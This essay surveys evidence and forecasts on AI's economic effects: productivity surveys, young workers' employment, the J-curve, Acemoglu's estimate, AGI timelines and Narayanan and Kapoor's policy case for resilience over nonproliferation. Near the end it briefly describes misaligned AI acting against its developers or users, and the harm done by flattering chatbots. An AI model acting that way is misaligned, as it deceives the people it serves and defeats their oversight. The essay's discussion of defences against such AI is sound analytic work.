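The same survey shows a similar gap between the benefits people report for themselves and those they report for their employers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people in May and June. Eighty per cent of respondents who used AI in their own work said it had made them more productive, but only 37% credited it with any positive effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the year before. The share reporting a significant effect, of at least 5% of earnings, also stayed flat at about 6%. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilots rose from 27% to 40% in a year.

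These are people's impressions, and McKinsey sells advice on AI. Earnings are a poor measure of productivity, because competition can force firms to pass the gains to customers. If every accounting firm can prepare a tax return in half the time, clients will eventually demand lower fees, and the firms may earn no more than before. About a fifth of respondents also said the cost of running AI had limited their use of it.

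In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the four-country survey that measured AI adoption, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain would be less than half a per cent a year, far below what a hype forecast requires. Managers have so far overestimated job losses from AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, the share expecting AI to shrink their workforce was about twice the share who reported a year later that it had.

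In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after chatbots arrived. By the end of 2024, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Even workers who used chatbots daily or reported large benefits earned no more as a result.

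Work had still changed. 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces that actively promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what AI had written. This would explain how an accountant could save several hours a week without any change in her pay or contract.

Firms in the Danish study may still have gained from AI. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't test whether revenue per worker had risen. Their pay data end in December 2024, before most of the progress in coding agents, and their comparison of users with non-users would miss any effect that was the same for both groups.

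### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most worrying evidence about jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could do or help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81), and this is the paper's headline figure.

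Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of mass job losses. Total employment at the firms in the sample grew by 6%, and even employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. Firms were hiring fewer exposed young workers but weren't dismissing them any faster than others.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) stress in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that these patterns don't prove AI is the cause. Their best evidence that it contributes comes from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

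The main rival explanation is remote work. Junior colleagues are harder to supervise and train over video calls, so firms that moved online after the pandemic may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (the rankings have a correlation of 0.77). When analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When the researchers included both, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

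The timing of the fall in junior hiring also fits remote work better than AI as an explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the junior share of hiring started falling in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

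Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adding Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis. Before that adjustment, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had grown 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and afterwards the gap was 15 points. Adjusting for education made much more difference. With interest rates, education and remote work included, the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

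It isn't clear whether to adjust for education, however, because AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But it would also remove the effect of anything else that may have hurt graduate jobs since 2022.

The two teams also measured different things. Lambert and Schindler looked at who firms hired up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how many young people firms employed up to June 2026. The employment gap has grown from 15% to 19% since July 2025, which Brynjolfsson's team considers a reason to suspect AI. But a single drop in hiring would also keep widening the gap for years. Everyone in the 22-to-25 age group leaves it within four years, so if firms started hiring fewer young people in late 2022, the number they employ could keep falling until late 2026. If remote work is the whole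 explanation, the gap should stop growing around then.

The US firms that use AI most seem to have hired more junior staff, which one wouldn't expect if AI were replacing them. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 firms in which entry-level employment at the heaviest spenders on AI grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. This doesn't show that AI creates junior jobs, because growing firms can afford both more AI and more staff. Humlum and Vestergaard make a better comparison by looking at changes before and after adoption. They found the same fall in young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use didn't account for it. AI could still be causing the fall if firms that use it take business from firms that don't, or if employers stop hiring because they expect to need fewer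 people later.

AI could be closing off some careers to young people without causing a jump in graduate unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI probably isn't driving the weak job market, because unemployment has risen over three years both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. That is good evidence of a wider slowdown. But it doesn't contradict the gap in the payroll data, because a graduate who can't get an accounting job and works in a shop counts as employed. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses in more exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%.

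### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had spent heavily on computers while recorded productivity grew slowly, which economists call the Solow paradox. Perhaps computers weren't very useful, perhaps statisticians were missing the benefits, or perhaps the benefits needed time, as they had with electric motors. The same explanations could apply to AI.

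Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson combined the last two in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to train people, redesign its work and build up data and procedures. All this is investment, but national accounts mostly don't record it as such, so at first the firm seems to use more labour to produce the same or less. Later the investment pays off, and statisticians credit the extra output to higher productivity because they didn't count the asset that helped produce it. Recorded productivity dips below the true figure and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

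Suppose the accounting office produces 100 units of work a year. For two years its staff spend a tenth of their time writing procedures for AI and learning where it goes wrong. In the third year they stop doing this, and the office produces 109 units. Four of the nine extra units are the return on the know-how they built, and five are a real gain in efficiency.

| | Before AI | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
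|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output per year | 100 | 90 | 109 |
| Unrecorded know-how built per year | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Recorded productivity, compared with before AI | – | −10% | +9% |
| True productivity, compared with before AI | – | No change | +5% |

Statisticians would first record a slump that didn't happen. They would then record 21% growth between the second and third years, which is about four times the real improvement.

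Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish workplaces seem to be at the bottom of a J-curve, since employers have invested in training and oversight without any visible effect on pay or hours. That is reasonable, but their data would look the same if the training were a waste of money.

A J-curve can hide only so much productivity growth. If AI had already raised true productivity by 5% and none of it appeared in the statistics, unrecorded investment would have had to grow by about 5% of total output. In working time, that is two hours a week for every full-time worker. Generative AI is involved in only about 6% of American working hours, and people presumably spend most of those hours on their ordinary work rather than on investment. The comparison is rough, because firms also invest time in AI without using it, for example in meetings and training. But it suggests that unrecorded investment could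 be hiding a productivity gain of perhaps 1% or 2%, and probably not an economic transformation.

### How to tell delayed gains from absent ones

Normalcy forecasts predict that AI will eventually bring large gains and that they will take decades. The J-curve makes the first prediction hard to refute, because defenders can treat any disappointing year as part of the dip. Defenders of the second prediction could also misuse the J-curve, by dismissing a sudden surge in productivity as the part of the curve where growth is overstated. Without a separate estimate of the hidden investment, almost any result can fit the theory. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson tried to estimate that investment from companies' stock-market values, reasoning that investors pay for know-how that accountants don't record. That method would be risky for AI in 2026, because a bubble would raise stock prices just as valuable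 know-how would.

The claim that AI will diffuse slowly is still easier to refute than the claim that gains will come eventually. A rapid fall in the number of accountants would be evidence against slow diffusion, as would clients getting twice as many correct audits from the same staff. The J-curve couldn't explain away either change, because it is a theory of how statisticians mismeasure output and investment.

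The most useful comparison would be between firms that adopted AI at different times. If the gains are only delayed, firms that started in 2023 should be pulling ahead of similar firms that started in 2025. He et al. saw something like this among individual developers, whose output was about 1.5 times its pre-adoption level after three months and twice its pre-adoption level after nine. But the models improved during the same months, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of longer use. A better test would compare experienced and new users of the same model in the same month.

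Records of how people spend their time would also help, because training and redesigning work are investments, and the hours they take should fall after a few years. If an accountant in 2030 still spends a day a week correcting AI's mistakes, that time is a regular part of using AI and won't raise productivity later. Researchers would need to measure results that customers care about, such as correct tax returns per hour of work, because the GitHub data show that the amount of code is a poor measure of the amount of useful software.

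The strongest evidence would come from an experiment that gave one random group of firms AI subscriptions, a second group the same subscriptions plus help with reorganising, and a third group neither, then followed all three for several years. If the reorganised firms pulled ahead, much of the missing gain would depend on time and management. If neither group with subscriptions did better than the third, the case for delayed gains would be much weaker, though defenders could still point out that factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity. People who expect delayed gains should therefore say in advance how many years they would allow.

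## How do assumptions about adoption and effectiveness become forecasts?

Many economists forecast AI's effect on productivity by multiplying three numbers:

productivity gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work where AI pays × average cost saving

Suppose the accounting office spends $1 million a year, including $200,000 on exposed tasks such as entering receipts. AI is worth using on $46,000 of that work and makes it 14.4% cheaper. The office saves $6,624 and produces the same accounts, so it gets about 0.66% more for each dollar it spends. Hulten's theorem (1978) extends this to a whole economy. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, total productivity rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of all costs.

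### Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66%

The percentages in that example come from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States over ten years. TFP is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it.

Acemoglu took ratings of how much of each occupation AI could affect and weighted the occupations by their wages, which gave an exposed share of 20%. He then used a study of computer vision, which found that AI could profitably do 23% of the tasks exposed to it. Two early experiments with generative AI gave an average labour saving of 27%, which he converted to an overall saving of 14.4% because labour is only part of a task's cost. Multiplying the three figures, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, gives 0.66%, which he treats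 as an upper limit.

He thinks the true figure is probably lower, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He assumes that at most 73% of exposed tasks are like this and that AI saves only a quarter as much on the others. These assumptions multiply the estimate by about 0.8 (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), lowering it to 0.53%. GDP could rise somewhat more than TFP if firms also invest more. His main estimates for GDP run from 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade.

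The arithmetic is correct, and Acemoglu says the inputs are speculative. The 23% looks like the weakest input. A firm often has to build a vision system for one particular job, but an accountant can try a chatbot on almost any task at very little cost. His first two inputs also imply that AI will affect only 4.6% of work within ten years, and American workers were already using generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours by the second quarter of 2026. The two measures differ somewhat because people can use AI where it isn't profitable, but 4.6% now looks low for a ten-year limit.

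### Other inputs, other forecasts

Because the inputs multiply, moderate disagreements about each one produce large disagreements about the result. Tripling all three of Acemoglu's inputs would raise his estimated gain 27-fold, to 18%.

Large savings also require a correction. An office that halves its costs gets twice as much for each dollar, a gain of 100%, not 50%. If *x* is the product of the three inputs, the gain is *x*/(1 − *x*), which is Amdahl's law applied to costs. The table uses this formula, and all its inputs except Acemoglu's are invented for illustration.

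| Forecast | Work exposed | Share of it where firms use AI | Average saving | Total costs saved | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 10 years | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Denial, 10 years | 30% | 40% | −5% | −0.6% | −0.6% |
| Normalcy, 10 years | 40% | 30% | 25% | 3% | 3% |
| Normalcy, 30 years | 60% | 70% | 50% | 21% | 27% |
| Hype, 10 years | 60% | 90% | 80% | 43% | 76% |

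A denial forecast doesn't fit Acemoglu's original formula, which counts only work where AI saves more than it costs and so can't give a negative answer. Bender and Hanna think managers often buy AI that costs more than it saves once the cost of fixing its errors is included. The second input therefore has to cover all the work where firms use AI, including work where it loses money.

A normalcy forecaster rejects the hype row's date but could accept every input in it as a description of 2070. A doom forecaster could accept the same row for the next ten years, because the formula has no term for a catastrophe.

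The hype row works out to growth of about 5.8% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country. Some writers on AI discuss growth of around 30% a year, which would multiply output by nearly 14 in ten years. AI would have to remove 93% of the cost of everything the economy produces to achieve that under this formula. Forecasts that high depend on effects the formula leaves out.

### What the formula leaves out

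AI may create new tasks. Acemoglu agrees that these could raise productivity more than savings on old tasks do, but he points out that some will be harmful, such as making deepfakes or designing addictive apps. He borrows figures from a study of social media, in which each user brought in about $53 a month in revenue but lost the equivalent of $19 in welfare. If harmful uses of AI had the same ratio and added 2% to GDP, people would be worse off by 2% × 19/53, or 0.72%. He calls this calculation very speculative, but it shows that GDP growth can be a poor measure of whether a hype forecast's good results have arrived.

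Large price changes cause a different problem, because the formula uses today's spending. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extrapolates from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to a gain of about 20% over ten years. Its exposed share, 19.9%, is almost the same as Acemoglu's, but it assumes that using AI is profitable for all of that work and projects a 175.1% rise in productivity there. Multiplying those two figures by labour's 57% share of costs gives the 20%.

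A rise of 175.1% can't be a cost saving, because a saving can't exceed 100%. Work that goes 2.75 times as fast takes 36% of the time, so the saving is 64%. With that figure, the formula gives 7%. The higher estimate is right only if the extra output is worth as much as the original output. An accountant who can prepare 2.75 times as many tax returns needs 2.75 times as many clients, or other work that is just as valuable. Demand might grow that much for software or legal advice, which many people can't afford now. It probably won't for tax returns, because people don't need that many more of them.

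Acemoglu also leaves out faster science, because he doesn't expect it to bring large advances within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses the most important ones in a sentence. That is a fair complaint about his paper's scope. Suppose research normally adds 1% a year to productivity and AI makes research 50% more productive. The extra 0.5% a year would add up to about 5% in a decade, more than seven times Acemoglu's total. But he may be right that large advances will take longer than ten years, since a drug that AI discovers in 2027 still has to go through trials.

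The formula is least useful for AI that replaces whole workers. In every row of the table, people still do the work that AI can't, and their time limits what the economy can produce. With strong AGI, a firm could add AI workers by buying more computers, and some of those workers could do research or build more computers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise models in which this feedback makes growth accelerate. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

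### What economists expect

According to Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise global GDP by 7% and add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years. The American gain compounds to 16%, about 24 times Acemoglu's own estimate. The bank then had very little data on how people used chatbots at work. A comparison in Karger and colleagues suggests that by 2025 its general forecast for American growth in the late 2020s was no higher than 2.1% a year. If Goldman Sachs still expected AI to add 1.5 points, it must have expected most of that gain to come later, or the rest of the economy to barely grow.

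Later estimates of this kind also vary widely. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Karger and colleagues report its estimate as a gain of 1.5% by 2035. They also cite Aghion and Bunel, who estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, or roughly 5% to 14% over a decade, depending on their assumptions about adoption and how many tasks AI can do profitably.

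*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares GDP forecasts from across the literature and concludes that they differ so much largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. If so, the disagreement is about technology, and better evidence on capabilities should settle it.

The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests otherwise. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and the public about three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The researchers told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or other obstacles could still delay its use.

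| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. On these medians, becoming certain of that scenario would raise an economist's forecast for the late 2040s by only one percentage point. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it would arrive. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven diffusion. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

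These findings can both be right. Published models of AGI predict much faster growth than models of today's AI, but the economists in the survey mostly doubted that the real economy would behave like the AGI models.

It is harder to say whether the economists took the rapid scenario literally. In that scenario, firms would have had nearly twenty years by the late 2040s to adopt machines that outperform people at most tasks, yet the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% today. That is a very strong version of the normalcy forecast. The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. Their pooled ranges for the rapid scenario imply a one-in-ten chance of growth above about 8.4% in the late 2040s.

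The sample was also small. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, which took about eight hours, and 69 economists remained after checks. A denial forecaster would have struggled to answer it too, because even in the slow scenario, AI handles half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.

### Dates for AI and dates for its effects

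Many well-known forecasts give a date for a capability, which people read as a date for social change. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that machines could feasibly automate 21.5% of the tasks people were paid to do, and that the share would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Employers hadn't replaced a fifth of the workforce in 2018, so the respondents weren't predicting what employers would do. Nobody can properly grade the forecast of 40% by 2023, because "feasibly" doesn't specify who would pay for the automation or who would tolerate its mistakes.

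The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts called LEAP, and defines AGI more carefully. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. (A footnote there gives a stricter definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance.)

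The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and they gave that an 80% chance. Once the other 20% is included, the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance moves to the late 2050s. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

The same experts forecast AI's effects on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would reach level 8 by 2040 and another 35% that it would reach level 9 or 10. Yet their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Either many of them expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without being AGI, or comparisons with agriculture are too vague to produce consistent answers. The second explanation seems more likely, since agriculture took thousands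 of years to have its effects.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a much narrower event, the arrival of the "Automated Coder". This is AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple way to estimate the date. It assumes that uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, grows so that uplift minus 1 rises exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that uplift is 2 now and will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. He thinks uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

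The starting point affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, because METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 delays the result by only about two years, to spring 2030. His evidence for the doubling time comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up. Those estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo allows for the staff being too optimistic, but if their bias grew over time, it would look the same as faster progress.

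The group's forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Someone who expects regulation or a long pause could accept the calculation and still expect a much later date. An Automated Coder also might not help the accounting office, which has no software engineers.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Capability or effect | Figure |
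|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US total factor productivity | Effect | At most 0.66% over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US productivity growth | Effect | 1.5 points a year for ten years |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | US GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Effect | 2.5% a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | Capability | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
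| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Capability | 60% by January 2030 |
| Metaculus | Parity with people on exam questions | Capability | 95% by 2040 |

The capability forecasts don't contradict the effect forecasts. An economist could expect both an Automated Coder by 2030 and growth of 2.5% a year, and many of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed hold roughly that combination of views.

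### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Experts have tended to underestimate progress on tests. In the survey that opened on April 20th 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed tasks that took people 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3. On May 8th, before the survey had closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. METR's estimates for the best models are imprecise, so this one result doesn't prove much, but the experts had expected about that much progress to take more than eight months.

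The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues may be underestimating adoption too. They expected AI to assist with 10.1% of American working hours in 2030, but if the S-curve for working hours continues at its recent pace, the share will pass that level around mid-2028. Their forecast may be low partly because the survey used an estimate of 3.35% for 2024, and the researchers behind that series have since revised their figures upwards.

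Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have shifted back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, so that a change in who is answering isn't mistaken for a change of mind. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their dates later and then earlier again. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but when nearly everyone moves together, they are probably reacting to the same few product releases. Agreement among ten such forecasters is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones.

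The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario *AI 2027* against events, which few forecasters do with their own work. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. The group thinks the scenario was accurate about the automation of coding in early 2026 and about how far Chinese models would trail American ones. It was less accurate about mid-2026, when it predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects and that the leading American laboratory would become secure against organised criminals and insiders. Its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, at least on the survey measure the group had chosen.

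The authors scored their own predictions, and the percentage depends on which predictions they include and how they average them. This update leaves out some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. The bigger limitation is that 2025 and 2026 are the least controversial part of the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for rapid progress in capabilities, so a good score on coding in 2026 is only weak evidence for *AI 2027* over their view. They dispute the scenario's account of what happens after AI takes over the research.

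Kokotajlo's earlier record is more revealing because it covers five years. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published the scenario "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that its predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI hasn't been used to manipulate elections the way many people predicted, while AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers.

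They conclude that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects on society. One scenario is weak evidence for that, though it comes from someone whose technical predictions were unusually good. The conclusion also counts against confident forecasts of normalcy, because if nobody can predict a technology's social effects even after correctly predicting the technology, "slowly, over decades" is as uncertain as any other answer.

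Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, and decline to write dated scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on what people and institutions choose to do. That is consistent, but it leaves them with fewer predictions that could be proved wrong. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be pretty much like 2025. If that comes true, it still won't show which side is right, because the *AI 2027* team agreed to much the same forecast in the Asterisk statement.

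## What does slow diffusion imply for the handling of AI risks?

People who agree that 2027 will look much like 2025 can still disagree about what governments should do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it, and that a long chain of decisions separates a new capability from its effects on society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls these decisions "points of leverage". If deployment is also gradual, they argue, people have time to use them, so governments can worry less about how fast developers improve their models.

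Suppose a new model can prepare tax returns for the accounting office without supervision, but adds a made-up deduction to one return in 200. Before it can do much damage, the partners have to buy it, their insurer has to agree to cover its work, and clients have to accept it. If only 2% of offices adopt it in the first year, the tax authority can spot the made-up deductions while they affect few returns, and warn the other offices. This doesn't require anyone to predict the fault or stop the developer from training the model.

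This reasoning works well for accidents whose cause is easy to trace. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that American meatpackers, mines and steamboat operators once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore the harm, until regulation made the companies pay for it. But the essay also notes that regulators have been slow to act on the harms that people blame on social media's recommendation algorithms. Those harms are harder to trace than a steamboat explosion, and researchers still disagree about how large they are. Slow diffusion gives governments time to respond, but they can waste it if nobody measures the harm.

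### Resilience at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be "downstream" of the model, where an attack would do its damage. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into giving away a password or money. The same request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, so a model can't refuse the fraudsters without also refusing honest users. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whoever or whatever wrote the message. In the accounting office, a rule that someone must phone the client before changing any bank details would stop many frauds, including those that use a model no government controls.

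They make the same argument about biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not AI is involved.

They also expect downstream defences to help against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Some of these defences are already standard in computer security. For example, an office can let an AI agent read the ledgers but not move money, and have it stop automatically when it tries something unusual.

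The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI researchers, unlike the astronomers, don't know how long they have and can't do anything comparable to calculating an asteroid's path.

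Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to limit harm, absorb shocks and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compared four ways of governing new technologies. Risk analysis and precaution try to prevent harm, and liability makes someone pay for it afterwards. Resilience, the fourth, combines elements of both approaches, because people act in advance to limit damage they may not have foreseen. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four kinds.

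| Kind of measure | Examples | "No regret"? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building the capacity to defend and govern | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, AI literacy | Yes |
| Defences against specific harms | Early warning systems, reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for software developers to use AI in defence | Yes |
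| Openness and competition | Open models, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three kinds will help however AI develops. The fourth relies on their forecast being right. They admit that this kind could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend that governments pursue it cautiously and stay ready to change the policy.

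Releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is hard to reverse because a government can't recall a model from everyone who has copied it. By contrast, a government can reorganise its regulators again if the first attempt fails. Following the advice about caution therefore means trying the reversible measures in this group first.

The legal scholar Paul Ohm is broadly sympathetic, but in a review for Jotwell he writes that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and say too little about how AI will strengthen people who already have too much power. Their programme includes competition, but Ohm considers measures like that mild. He thinks runaway harm is likely mainly because a few investors will profit from it, and he would rather deal with that directly.

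### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. They are appealing if AI might become superintelligent, because a government can monitor a few companies far more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor reject them, with limited exceptions.

They don't think governments could enforce such policies for long. Many organisations have already published their code and training methods, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of matching today's models. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. A government would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to maintain the same level of control.

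The policies would also concentrate power in a few companies, and many applications would then depend on the same model. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If most accounting firms used one model, a single flaw could expose all their clients. Fewer researchers could look for such flaws, because only the companies' own staff would have full access to the models.

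A society that relies on keeping AI scarce would also have few other defences ready if the restriction failed. It could fail because someone leaks a model or a rival learns to train its own.

The essay argues that nonproliferation could help create the danger it is meant to prevent. If developers don't trust users, they may leave safety decisions to the AI system and give it more personal data so that it can judge what people intend. For example, a chatbot might read someone's search history before deciding whether to answer a question. This is a reasonable worry about some safety features, but it hardly applies to licences or export controls, which don't require anyone to give an AI system more access or autonomy.

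The argument about enforcement is also much stronger against permanent restrictions than against temporary ones. Even if everyone will have a capability within a year, giving defenders access a few months earlier may be worthwhile.

### Derek Thompson's objection

An attacker with a capable model can skip most of the stages that make diffusion slow, because they don't have to persuade partners, retrain staff or wait for a change in the law. The time and leverage that protect the accounting office from a bad tax program may therefore not protect it from an attacker.

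The journalist Derek Thompson raises the issue of AI's dangers in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He praises the normalcy view and agrees that the economy fits it so far, with average growth and American unemployment under 5%, but he also asks, "what if it's wrong?"

According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply two weeks later, Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect. He concludes that governments may need "extraordinary" regulations to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

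Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers needn't wait for diffusion, but say that only their argument about jobs depends on it. Their argument about misuse depends on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more and whether society can strengthen the defenders. This is a large concession, because the figures on slow adoption don't show which side will benefit more, and someone can accept all of them and still expect AI to cause a disaster.

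As evidence that defenders can come out ahead, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that earlier changes were painless. When malware first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

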